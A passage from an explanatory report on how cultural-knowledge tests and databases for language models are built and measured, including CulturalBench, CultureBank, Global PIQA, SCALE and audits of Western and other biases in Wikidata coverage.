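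Letting annotators tick several options addresses the problem of options that were meant to be wrong but are correct. For example, one question asks what utensils Chinese people usually use. The expected answer is chopsticks, but people in China also use spoons. Of the 1,696 questions, 142 (about one in twelve) had more than one option that at least four annotators accepted. The writers presumably meant most of these questions to have a single answer. This suggests that the problem is fairly common, although BLEND's rate may differ because it chooses its wrong options differently.

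Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the options can give away the answer. Chopsticks, for example, are associated with China whatever the question is. Chiu and colleagues used a program that represents the meanings of words as lists of numbers to pick the option closest in meaning to the country's name. Without seeing the questions, it got 40.4 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

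The team therefore made a harder version, in which the model judges each of the four options separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Random guessing then succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25 per cent of the time. Even a model that makes each judgement correctly nine times out of ten gets credit for only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the questions if its mistakes are independent.

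### How selecting for failure changes a test

GPT-4 Turbo filtered the items for CUBE and was likely to remove those it did not recognize. Adversarial writing has the opposite effect, because writers discard or rework questions the model already answers correctly.

In the extreme case, writers keep only the questions that one particular model gets wrong. That model then scores zero on the finished test whether it knew 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the facts the writers first thought of, so its score no longer estimates how much it knows about a culture.

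CulturalBench is less extreme, because although its platform encourages writers to defeat the verifier, the later filters check for relevance and agreement among annotators, not whether the verifier failed. The best model tested got 89.6 per cent on the ordinary multiple-choice version, so models of the time could answer many of the questions. Even so, people made the questions difficult on purpose, so a model's score is probably lower than it would be on ordinary questions about the same cultures.

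Selecting for failure also collects errors. Suppose that people write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong or ambiguous answer. The model gets 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions right and misses the other 190. It also "misses" 40 of the 50 flawed ones, because its answer differs from the faulty key. If the test keeps only the misses, the share of flawed questions rises from 5 per cent to

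40 / (190 + 40) ≈ 17 per cent

A test built this way therefore needs much stricter checking than an ordinary questionnaire. The four-out-of-five rule provides that checking, but it also narrows what the test covers. The questions most likely to survive are about things that nearly everyone in a country knows but that a model tends to get wrong. A question about a custom that only half the population knows fails the vote, and one that the verifier answers easily is likely to be dropped before then.

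A question can also be difficult because of its wording. If a writer turns "What do Singaporeans use to reserve seats?" into a question about what they would not use, a model may answer incorrectly because it overlooks the "not", even if it knows the custom.

Comparisons between countries also become harder to interpret. A model trained on a lot of text about the United States will correctly answer most of the questions an American writer first suggests, so the writer has to look for more obscure facts. A writer from Zimbabwe may find a question the model gets wrong on the first attempt. The American questions would then be harder than the Zimbabwean ones, and the test would understate how much more accurate the model is about the United States.

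Finally, the questions are tailored to the weaknesses of whichever model the writers tried them on. The CulturalBench platform used OpenAI models, which could bias the test against that company's models. Any such bias seems to have been too small to decide the ranking, since OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in most regions.

### What people post without being asked

A questionnaire can only produce answers to the questions that researchers thought of. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, looked instead at what people volunteer online. From the video platform TikTok they took about 34,000 posts and 720,000 English-language comments, dating from May 2019 to August 2023, with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They then processed the comments as follows:

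1. A small language model, trained on 280 labelled examples, picks out the comments about culture. It was right for 79 of 100 test comments.
2. A larger model, Meta's Llama-2-70B, fills in a form for each custom that a comment mentions. The fields include the cultural group, the setting, who does what to whom, and the topic. It filled in 82 per cent of the fields correctly in a test.
3. A program converts each form into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts similar forms into a cluster. "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips" should end up together. The program drops clusters with fewer than five entries.
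4. Another language model summarises each cluster in a single statement, called a cultural descriptor.
5. Software and human reviewers remove abusive or controversial content and personal details.

This process produced 11,754 descriptors from TikTok and 11,236 from the discussion site Reddit. Besides countries, the descriptors cover groups such as Californians, Asian Americans and international students.

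The form in step 2 also has an agreement field, set to 1 or 0, to record differing views. A descriptor's agreement level is the average of this field over its cluster. If four comments state that people in Japan do not tip and a fifth disagrees, the level is 0.8. The summary can also describe a disagreement, as in a descriptor from South Africa where some people are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately, while others are not.

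An agreement level describes the people who happened to comment, so a level of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of Japanese people agree. The form does not record who the commenters are, so a remark about Japan may come from a tourist. Most clusters are also small. Of the 1,169 descriptors that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing models, 924 came from clusters of 20 entries or fewer. In a cluster of five entries, one dissenting comment changes the level by 0.2.

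CultureBank's clusters average 0.14 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, which means that many of them overlap. Some customs may therefore be split between several descriptors, and some descriptors may combine different customs, in which case the agreement level mixes opinions on different things.

Four annotators reviewed a sample of 200 descriptors and judged 93.3 per cent of those from TikTok to be "traceable", meaning that one can find related information on the internet. Shi and colleagues chose this standard because personal accounts are difficult to fact-check. Traceability is a much weaker standard than truth, since a popular stereotype is easy to trace even if it is false.

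Testing a model on a descriptor also requires a question. A language model invents a realistic situation and a question about it, and GPT-4 judges whether the tested model's reply implies the descriptor. For the descriptor about tipping in Japan, the question was which gesture to use to say "thank you" there. Recommending a small bow would be good advice, but a strict judge would give it no credit because it implies nothing about tips.

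### Speakers as authors

In the projects described so far, researchers design the test and other people supply the material. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) left most of the design to speakers of the languages being tested. More than 350 contributors from over 65 countries wrote questions for their own languages, and the collection now covers 141 language varieties. Each question offers two solutions to an everyday problem, a format taken from PIQA, an English test of practical common sense.

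The organisers announced the project in late June 2025 and set a deadline of 15 September. They advertised on social media, a mailing list for linguists and the channels of groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They wrote directly to researchers with experience in particular languages and encouraged contributors to recruit others. For languages still missing after the deadline, they agreed later dates with individual volunteers.

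Each group had to submit at least 100 questions that an average native speaker could probably answer. The guidelines suggested topics such as local food, customs and folklore, but let groups choose how to write the questions. One group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Of the 146 groups, 16 used a language model to draft questions. Two of these reported what share of the drafts they kept: 14.6 and 22 per cent.

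At least one native speaker wrote or checked every question. The organisers do not speak most of the languages, so they inspected machine translations of the questions into English. They dropped about 2,000 of the 31,000 questions, mainly because they were too easy or did not fit the task. They also found two datasets in which many answers were the wrong way round, and worked with the authors to correct them. Contributors later corrected most of the English translations and checked their questions again, changing 7.3 per cent of the questions in the original language.

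The final set has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, with preference given to those that Chang and colleagues classed as culturally specific. Such questions make up 59.9 per cent of the whole set, but 100 per cent for Amharic and Yoruba, 13 per cent for English and 3 per cent for Canadian French. A high score in Canadian French is therefore weak evidence of a model's knowledge of Quebec.

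Each language has different questions, so some sets are harder than others. To compare languages directly, the team wrote a second set of questions in English, avoiding local customs as far as possible, and had native speakers correct machine translations into 131 language varieties. The team still had to drop a question about sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve". Two questions about compass directions did not work in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east and west.

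The organisers of Global PIQA did not pay contributors but offered them all co-authorship, which the vast majority accepted. Chang and colleagues argue that paid annotators have little incentive to write good questions, whereas researchers who will be co-authors have the expertise and motivation to do so. The drawback is that most contributors are language-technology researchers. Ousidhoum and colleagues took an intermediate approach when they extended BLEND. A "language lead" for each new dataset joined the core team and recruited five local speakers to supply the answers.

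The original BLEND paid its annotators and thanked by name those who wanted to be named, but it lists its crowdworkers only as "annotators from Prolific", the platform that supplied them. Naming contributors is fairer to them and makes it easier to ask them about errors. When the organisers of Global PIQA found reversed answers, they could go back to the people who had written them. This would be hard with a CultureBank descriptor, which a model summarised from comments by strangers.

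## Which kinds of cultural fact each source contains

Wikidata has the most facts about things with names, such as towns, songs and football clubs. It has little about what people cook on a weekday or how they behave at a wedding. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) notes that even large knowledge graphs cover singers, cities and sports teams but contain very little about everyday objects and human behaviour. BLEND's questionnaire covers such behaviour but yields far fewer facts than Wikidata queries.

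*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which extracts cultural knowledge from language models, divides daily life into 11 topics and 65 subtopics, including daily routines, child-rearing, death and traditional games. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) gathered data on rituals, such as how many hours each one lasts and how many people take part. Both projects set out to store this material as a graph, so the obstacles to recording it in Wikidata are the site's rules for new items, its stock of properties and its editors' interests, rather than the graph format.

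### Why habits rarely enter Wikidata

Every item in Wikidata must meet its community's notability criteria. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of missing content, suggests that this requirement may create a gap in "everyday" occupations. The requirement probably affects everyday customs too, since few people publish anything about them. The review sorts the known gaps by gender, race, wealth, occupation, geography, language and date, but has no category for customs or habits. Researchers therefore seem to have studied whose facts are missing more than what kinds of fact are.

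Even when a custom has an item in Wikidata, editors need suitable properties to describe it. Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020) looked for common sense in Wikidata and found that it often lacked both the facts and any way to express them. Editors could attach a minimum or maximum value to a triple, for example, but not a typical one, so they could not record in this way that chairs typically have four legs. They also had no relation for symbolism (red as a sign of danger) and no way to state the purpose of an activity. Descriptions of customs often depend on such information. The fact that Singaporeans usually reserve seats with packets of tissues involves both what is typical and what an object is for.

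Ilievski and colleagues measured how much common sense Wikidata contained by keeping only triples that linked two general concepts, such as "shower" and "bathroom". They dropped rare words and specialist relations, mostly from biology. Of 1.1 billion triples in May 2020, 101,771 remained, or fewer than one in 10,000. About 71 per cent of these classify something, such as the saxophone as a woodwind instrument, and only 2,469 describe what something is used for. This subset had grown 2.4-fold since December 2017, while Wikidata as a whole had grown 2.7-fold.

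However, the count is a poor measure of cultural practice. Ilievski and colleagues were looking for knowledge that nearly everyone shares, so they filtered out named things, which they identified by the capital letters in their English labels. This rule would remove "Japanese tea ceremony", and their filter for rare words would remove many local dishes. The missing relations are better evidence, because their absence limits what editors can record about any culture.

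### Three ways to fill one list

BLEND and a Wikidata test cover different things, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the question. SCALE, a repository by Stepanyan and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because it gathers the same kind of fact in several ways. They first described the repository, which is largely the work of Google Research, in October 2025. Each entry is a named item linked to a country and a topic, such as the kimono (Japan, clothing) or lavash, a flatbread (Armenia, cuisine).

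| Route | Countries | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata search | 29 | Clothing and accessories, cuisine, holidays and festivals, landmarks, historical events, sportspeople, sports teams |
| Suggestions from a language model | 29 | The same seven |
| Contributions from people in the country | 9 | Clothing and accessories, cuisine, holidays and festivals |

The Wikidata search works down the class hierarchy, as CUBE does, but covers more topics. It uses a copy of the database from August 2024. The team collected the items in English, the language in which Wikidata had most of them for every country.

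For the second route, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the Wikidata items for one country and topic and asked it for 30 others. The team did this ten times, each time adding the latest suggestions to the list of items to avoid, which produced up to 300 candidates for each country and topic.

Language models can invent plausible festivals and dishes, so Stepanyan and colleagues had people check some of the suggestions. They ranked the suggestions by popularity in Google searches and sent the bottom 30 per cent to annotators, because they expected obscure items to be the most likely to be false. Three people from the relevant country judged whether each item was part of that country's culture and belonged to the stated topic, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. The other 70 per cent were included without this check, and the team acknowledges that they may contain errors.

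They chose the lenient rule to keep regional items that many people in a country do not know. Some invented numbers show what this costs. Suppose that one person in three knows a certain regional dish, and that an annotator wrongly accepts a made-up dish one time in ten. The chance that at least one of three annotators says "yes" is:

regional dish: 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70 per cent

made-up dish: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

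If the rule required two votes, it would accept the made-up dish only about 3 per cent of the time, but it would also accept the regional dish only 26 per cent of the time. CulturalBench requires four votes out of five, the opposite extreme from SCALE. A strict rule makes sense for an answer key, where a model loses a mark for each error in the key, and a lenient one makes sense for a repository meant to be broad.

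The third route relied on people in Brazil, Germany, Ghana, Japan, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The team chose cuisine, clothing and festivals because structured databases contain less about these topics. It is unclear whether the roughly 200 new items per topic were the total for all nine countries (about 22 per country) or the number for each country.

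On either reading, members of a culture could name dishes, clothes and festivals that both Wikidata and a language model had missed. SCALE has no topic for manners, routines or family life, so it shows that Wikidata lacks many named items but doesn't test how much Wikidata lacks about habits. Asking people does not by itself produce facts about everyday practice, because people asked to list festivals will give the names of festivals.

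### A large share is not good coverage

Landmarks and historical events make up about 90 per cent of the data collected for SCALE. The language model could add at most 300 items for any country and topic, so most of this imbalance must come from Wikidata.

Landmarks outnumber the other categories partly because the search for them was broader. It started from nearly 40 classes, including "building", "bridge" and "cemetery", compared with four for cuisine, five for clothing and three for holidays.

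The world also contains far more buildings than festivals. If Wikidata lists 20,000 of a country's 100,000 notable buildings and 150 of its 200 festivals, it covers a fifth of the buildings and three quarters of the festivals, even though festivals make up less than 1 per cent of the list. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows what a user will mostly find in the data, but it is not enough by itself to show that Wikidata covers cuisine worse than landmarks. The new items from the nine countries are stronger evidence of a gap, because they are true items that the other routes missed.

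Even SCALE's landmarks may have gaps. Stepanyan and colleagues used SCALE to see which countries two models mention when a prompt names none, such as a request for a list of beautiful landmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0 for French landmarks, which would mean that none of its answers mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre or anything else in France. It seems more likely that SCALE lacked the French landmarks Gemini named or that the program failed to match them. GPT-4o scored 0.08 for French landmarks but 1.00 for American ones, which points to the same problem.

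### Estimating the items that nobody listed

Nobody knows how many dishes Ghana has, but two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total, and therefore each list's coverage. Ecologists use this method, called mark and recapture, to count animals. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40 per cent of the fish in a new catch have marks. If 40 per cent of all the fish in the pond are marked, the pond holds 7 / 0.4, or about 17 fish, which is close to the real number of 18.

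For dishes, let N be the unknown total, n₁ the number in the database, n₂ the number on a list from members of the culture, and m the number on both. The share of the people's list that is also in the database is m / n₂. If a dish's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other, this should be close to the database's share of all dishes, n₁ / N. Setting the two equal gives:

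m / n₂ = n₁ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database lists 400 dishes from a country, people there name 150, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 150 / 60 = 1,000 dishes, of which the database has 40 per cent. The share of people's dishes that are in the database, 60 out of 150, gives the same estimate.

The estimate fails if both lists favour famous dishes. Another invented example has 200 famous dishes and 800 local ones. The database contains 90 per cent of the famous dishes, and people name 80 per cent of them, but each list has only 10 per cent of the local dishes.

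| | True number | In the database | Named by people | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dishes | 200 | 180 | 160 | 144 |
| Local dishes | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| All dishes | 1,000 | 260 | 240 | 152 |

The formula now gives 260 × 240 / 152, or about 411 dishes, although there are 1,000. The database therefore appears to cover 63 per cent of the cuisine when it covers only 26 per cent. Famous dishes account for nearly all the overlap, which makes both lists look much more complete than they are. The estimate leaves out the facts that community collection is supposed to find.

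Applying the formula separately to famous and local dishes solves the problem in this example, giving 180 × 160 / 144 = 200 and 80 × 80 / 8 = 800. With real data, this requires a measure of fame, such as search counts, and dishes within each group would still differ. Asking people from several regions what they eat at home, as well as what their country is known for, should also make the second list less dependent on fame.

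Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a program misses 20 of the 60 matches in the first example because the lists spell dishes' names differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 dishes to 1,500. The formula fails if a model is told to avoid known items. Gemini received the Wikidata list with instructions to name other things, so the two lists should not overlap, and the formula would divide by zero. For the community contributions, Stepanyan and colleagues report how many items were new but not how many repeated existing ones. With that second number, they could have estimated the coverage of cuisine, clothing and festivals in each of the nine countries.

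For many customs, it is unclear what a complete list would contain. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* gives the example of hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but one could also count going for a walk or eating chocolate as hobbies, so there is no definite total. Ways to greet a neighbour have no definite total either. One can still check whether a list contains the greetings that people in a sample reported, but this measures coverage of that sample, not of the whole culture.

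### Estimates from Wikidata's own edits

*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to estimate the size of a class, such as volcanoes, without a second list. Each time an editor adds or changes a triple that involves a volcano, the edit counts as a sighting of that volcano, up to once every 30 days. If editors keep adding sightings of new volcanoes, many more are probably missing. If they only edit volcanoes that have already been sighted, the class is probably nearly complete.

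Several formulas turn this idea into a number. One of the simplest, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the number of items already in the class (D), the total number of sightings (n) and the number of items sighted exactly once (f₁):

estimated total = D / (1 − f₁ / n)

The fraction f₁ / n estimates the chance that the next sighting will be of a new item. If 1,000 sightings (n) include 200 items seen only once (f₁), the chance is 0.2, and a class with 400 items seen so far should have 400 / 0.8 = 500 in total.

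Luggen and colleagues used Wikidata as it was in 2018 to test several estimators on eight classes whose true size they could find elsewhere. The Good–Turing estimates below are approximate and come from the published average gap between the estimate and the number of recorded items.

| Class | In Wikidata | True number | Share recorded | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,256 | 6,258 | almost 100% | 6,257 |
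| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 98% | 850 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% | 4,700 |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 85% | 1,370 |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 84% | 11,000 |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 78% | 150 |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 68% | 64 |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% | 589,000 |

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* counts five of the eight classes as successes, which fits the table if errors of up to about 10 per cent are acceptable. The other three estimates are all too low. Wikidata lacked nearly a third of Mexico's cathedrals, but the estimate was that only one was missing. Editors had probably kept returning to the same well-known cathedrals, as in the example of the famous dishes. The true number of mountains is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a mountain.

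The method assumes that a class has a fixed size, that edits are independent and that an item's chance of being edited stays constant. Bulk imports break these assumptions. When someone added many van Gogh paintings at once, some estimates temporarily rose far above the true number. Luggen and colleagues identified people and musicians as classes strongly biased towards their popular members, and hoped to develop other methods for them.

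They also applied one of the estimators to other classes in Wikidata. The classes that looked complete included the communes of France, the municipalities of Japan and the villages of Burkina Faso. Local museums, waterfalls and red telephone boxes looked incomplete. Many of the apparently complete classes have an official register that someone can copy, but family recipes and wedding customs do not. Neither the eight test classes nor the published examples include food or clothing, so how well the estimators work for those subjects is unknown.

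The same formula can be applied to people's answers, but it can give an estimate that is clearly too low. BLEND's six votes on American street food went to three foods, two of which got only one vote. The formula gives 3 / (1 − 2/6) = 4.5 street foods for the whole United States. The sample is tiny, but a larger one would not entirely solve the problem, because the question invites people to name the most typical foods. Good coverage would require asking each person for as many different foods as possible.

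These estimators count missing items, but an item can be present and still lack most of its details. A common shortcut is to assume that an item with any value for a property has all of them. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, this works well for birthplace and nationality, where most people have only one or two. It is unsuitable for ingredients, since many dishes in FmLAMA have only one listed. A long Wikipedia article about an item is a better sign that its Wikidata entry is complete, but the survey's evidence for this comes from properties such as awards, not from recipes or customs.

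### Whether a cultural database helps a model answer

Another way to test coverage is to give a language model information from a database and see whether its answers improve. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from BLEND on ten countries. For each question, a program added five short texts from a database to the prompt. In some versions, the model filtered out texts it classified as irrelevant before answering. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the team also tried a Google search in place of the database.

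Search helped Gemini answer questions about Ethiopia. It got 60.3 per cent right unaided, 62.9 per cent with the best database setting and 74.2 per cent with search. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini unaided chose Real Madrid. The correct option was "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, which an internet search can find.

The database helped GPT-4o mini, which then did slightly better than Gemini with search. Across the three models tested, however, the best database setting got 80.5 per cent right, which was not significantly better than no lookup. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues blame "inadequate knowledge base coverage and a suboptimal retriever" (the retriever is the program that picks the texts), but they ran no experiment to separate the two causes.

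The contents of the database support their view that coverage was a problem:

| Source | What it contains | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 |
| CUBE | Names of dishes, landmarks and art, mostly from Wikidata | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | Practices described on TikTok and Reddit | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes of different nationalities | 6,871 |

BLEND mainly asks what people do in particular situations. CultureBank is the one source devoted to this subject, and only about 5 per cent of the texts came from it. A typical text from CUBE only links a name to a country, for example by stating that pamonha, a maize dish, is from Brazilian cuisine. This would not help with a question about when people eat it.

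CUBE also covered mostly the wrong countries for the test, since only one of its eight, the United States, was among the ten in the BLEND questions. Apart from the American ones, the nearly 200,000 texts would have been of little use even if BLEND had asked about landmarks. The disappointing result is weak evidence that Wikidata's kind of fact cannot help with everyday questions, because CUBE contained so few such facts about the countries in the test.

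A correct answer also doesn't prove that the database contained the fact. With some database settings, the model chose "coffee" although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. In one case, the only retrieved text was a general one about sport in Ethiopia, which may have steered the model away from foreign teams. A more direct test would have people search the whole database for the answers to a few hundred BLEND questions. The share of questions with no answer in the database would measure the gap in coverage, and the share whose answer was in the database but not in the five retrieved texts would measure how often the retriever failed.

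## Which countries and people each source represents

CUBE contains hundreds of thousands of dishes, landmarks and artworks from only eight countries. Wikidata has facts about every country, but far more about some than others. A fair comparison has to account for each country's size.

### A ratio and its baseline

A representation ratio divides one share by another:

representation ratio = group's share of the facts / group's share of the population

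A country that has 2 per cent of the world's people and is the subject of 6 per cent of a database's facts has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means that the country's share of the facts equals its share of the world's people.

The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the population, so only small groups can have very high ratios. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its ratio would be only about 5.6 even if every fact in the database were about India. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people could reach 100.

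Population is also the wrong baseline for some kinds of fact. Iceland and India each have one capital, so a complete list of capitals has several thousand times as many entries per person for Iceland as for India. Tests with equal quotas for each country have the same imbalance. BLEND has 500 questions about Azerbaijan and 500 about China, or about 140 times as many per person for Azerbaijan. Equal quotas make sense in a test that compares countries, because the precision of a country's score depends on the number of questions, not on its population.

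Another possible baseline is what users look for. Ripoll and colleagues describe a study by Abián and others, which found that Wikidata's coverage of people varied more with the wealth and development of their countries than users' information needs would suggest. But this baseline is also biased, since it leaves out people without internet access.

### The people in Wikidata

The most recent figures come from *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026). Kronk downloaded data on 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026. Only 38.26 per cent of them had a citizenship statement. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 per cent of these statements but have 14 per cent of the world's population.

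Kronk gives the region's representation ratio as 5.50, but this does not follow from the two shares:

53 / 14 ≈ 3.8

The published ratio would be right if the region had 77 per cent of the statements. The other 23 per cent, divided by the remaining 86 per cent of the population, would then give 0.27, the ratio that Kronk reports for the Global South. Both ratios may therefore come from a different count that the paper does not report. The figure of 3.8 is based on published shares, but it may be too low. Fourteen per cent is roughly the population share of all of Europe plus the United States and Canada, so if the 53 per cent covers only western Europe, the true ratio is higher.

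The regional figure also hides large differences between countries. The table combines Kronk's shares for the six most common countries with approximate population shares.

| Country | Share of citizenship statements | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.54% | 4.2% | 2.3 |
| Germany | 6.53% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Japan | 6.46% | 1.5% | 4 |
| France | 5.77% | 0.8% | 7 |
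| Indonesia | 4.07% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| Norway | 3.39% | 0.07% | 50 |

Indonesia has about as many statements as its population would suggest, while Norway has about 50 times as many as its population would suggest. Czech speakers are similarly overrepresented, making up 7.4 per cent of the people whose languages Wikidata records but only about 0.15 per cent of the world's population. A general preference for the West cannot explain why Norway is so far ahead of the United States. The cause may be a bulk import of a national register or library catalogue, but Kronk does not investigate this.

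These are shares of statements, not people. The 2,489,203 people with a recorded citizenship have 5,178,210 statements, or more than two each on average. Someone who lived through several German states, for example, can have a separate statement for each one.

The missing statements create more uncertainty than the double counting. Ignoring the double counting, about 20 per cent of the 6.5 million people are known to be from Western Europe or North America, 18 per cent are from elsewhere, and 62 per cent have no recorded citizenship. The region's true share could therefore be anything from 20 to 82 per cent. Kronk's statistical tests showed that citizenship statements are not missing purely at random. Other recorded details, such as how many Wikipedias have an article on the person, seem to explain many of the missing statements, but the tests cannot rule out that citizenship itself affects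 whether it is recorded. The 53 per cent is still the more useful figure for building a test, because a query that selects people by citizenship, as *DLAMA*'s does, finds only those whose citizenship is recorded.

In *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021) found that 57.1 per cent of people with a recorded citizenship were European, compared with 8.8 per cent of the world's population, a ratio of 6.5. North America's ratio was 3.0. Africa's was zero, but only because they counted just the 50 most common countries of citizenship, none of which they classed as African.

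Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that they compared people of all periods with today's population. Europe had roughly a quarter of the world's people in 1900, and its ratio against that baseline would be about 2.3. Because the database includes both medieval kings and living footballers, a fair baseline would have to use the population shares of each person's own time. The two audits define the regions differently, so they do not show that Western dominance has declined since 2021.

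### Names, villages and women

A person can be in Wikidata without a name in the language of the test. Kronk also counted how many people had a label in each language, and how many had a short description.

| Language | People with a label | People with a description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
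| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

A test in English and Swahili that required names in both languages could use at most one in twenty of these people. The figure of exactly 100 per cent for English is suspicious because editors can create an item without an English label, so the query may have returned only people who have one. If so, the audit leaves out everyone who has labels only in other languages, such as Arabic or Bengali, and understates how much of Wikidata is about people little known in the English-speaking world.

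Kronk compares label coverage with each language's share of the world's native speakers, but this baseline is misleading. Hindi is the first language of roughly 4 per cent of the world's people, so by this measure its label coverage of 18.2 per cent would count as strong over-representation. Every item can have a label in every language, so the natural target for each language is 100 per cent.

People from rural areas are even scarcer. Of the 1.8 million birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.48 per cent were rural, compared with 27.4 per cent of the world's population. This gives a ratio of 0.09 (the paper has 0.07). The classification relies on modern maps, so a village that has since become part of a city counts as urban. Editors may also record the nearest town, or the town with the hospital, instead of the village where the family lived. The real gap is therefore probably smaller,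 but these errors would have to be very large to account for all of it. Women make up 28.71 per cent of the people with a recorded gender, a ratio of 0.57.

### Biographies and culture

None of these figures directly measures how well Wikidata covers a country's food, festivals or art. In their review, Ripoll and colleagues called the evidence on cultural gaps "somewhat ambiguous".

Konieczny and Lewoniewski analysed 90 million Wikidata items and 40 million Wikipedia articles. They found signs of Americanisation in articles about Western cultures but not in others. It is unclear how much of this comes from Wikidata and how much from Wikipedia. Another study found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western ones, and that the difference for artworks was ninefold.

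The study of artists is better evidence here, because test builders draw on statements. It also shows why counting items is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database lists 60 Western artists with 40 statements each and 40 other artists with 10 statements each. Western artists make up 60 per cent of the artists but have 2,400 of the 2,800 statements. If a test draws statements at random, about 86 per cent of its questions will concern Western artists.

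Ripoll and colleagues also ask whether a gap originates in Wikidata or outside it. If a country has elected few women to the European Parliament, a database that lists few women among that country's members is accurate. They attribute the gap for artists to Wikidata, since the difference in statements does not reflect the number or notability of non-Western artists. The question is harder to answer for dishes and customs, because a well-known dish may have few published sources for an editor to cite.

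### How filters add skew

Test builders usually filter Wikidata, which can make its uneven coverage more uneven. *DLAMA* audits three older fact sets by counting the triples connected with 21 Western countries, across 26 properties that involve people or places. The 21 countries include the United States, Australia, France and Germany, but not Sweden or Poland.

| Fact set | How its builders chose triples | Western share |
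|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Wikidata triples that match the summary of an English Wikipedia article | 57.1% |
| X-FACTR | An equal sample from T-REx for each property | 62.7% |
| LAMA | A sample from T-REx, restricted to answers that are a single token | 63.6% |

The 21 countries have about a tenth of the world's people, so their ratio is around 6 in all three sets.

*DLAMA* attributes much of the skew to the English summaries, and its own data support this. Of its facts about Arab countries, 17.92 per cent also appear in T-REx, compared with 39.85 per cent of the Western facts in the same pair. The figures for the other two pairs are 22.64 against 44.43 per cent (Asian and Western) and 17.68 against 32.22 per cent (South American and Western). Western facts are thus about twice as likely to pass the filter. If a database contained equal numbers of Arab and Western facts and T-REx's filter passed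 them at these rates, the result would be

39.85 / (39.85 + 17.92) ≈ 69 per cent Western

X-FACTR has a higher Western share than T-REx because it samples equally from each property. In the audit, T-REx has 732,500 triples for the property "country", of which 44.0 per cent are Western, and only 29,724 for "employer", of which 91.2 per cent are Western. Together, these triples are 45.8 per cent Western. A sample of 1,000 from each property is about 68 per cent Western, because "employer" then counts as much as "country". When all 26 properties in T-REx count equally, their average Western share is 62.7 per cent, the same as X-FACTR's total, so equal sampling accounts for the whole increase.

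*DLAMA* suggests that LAMA's Western skew might result from its restriction to single-token answers. A token is a piece of text that a language model handles as one unit. Common English words are usually single tokens, but models split rarer words into several, so the restriction could exclude many foreign names. Its effect on the Western share varies by relation. The share rises from 57.7 to 79.9 per cent for the district or region in which a place lies, but falls from 63.8 to 41.9 per cent for citizenship and from 81.7 to 47.4 per cent for country of origin. One reason for the decreases may be that "Japan" and "Egypt" are short names, whereas Wikidata's "United States of America" is several words long.

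These effects nearly cancel out. If each property in LAMA had the same Western share as in T-REx, LAMA would be 63.3 per cent Western, and it is actually 63.6 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes from LAMA's limit of about 1,000 triples for most properties, which is similar to X-FACTR's. The single-token rule changes which Western facts are in the test far more than how many.

### What balancing cannot repair

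*DLAMA* responds to this skew by capping each property at 1,000 triples, but the cap cannot add facts that Wikidata lacks. Besides the shortage of Arab record labels, Wikidata has only 67 triples about Arab sister cities that meet *DLAMA*'s conditions, compared with 468 about Western ones.

Balancing two groups also does nothing about the balance within each group. *DLAMA* reports the entropy of the answers for each property, which measures how varied they are:

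entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

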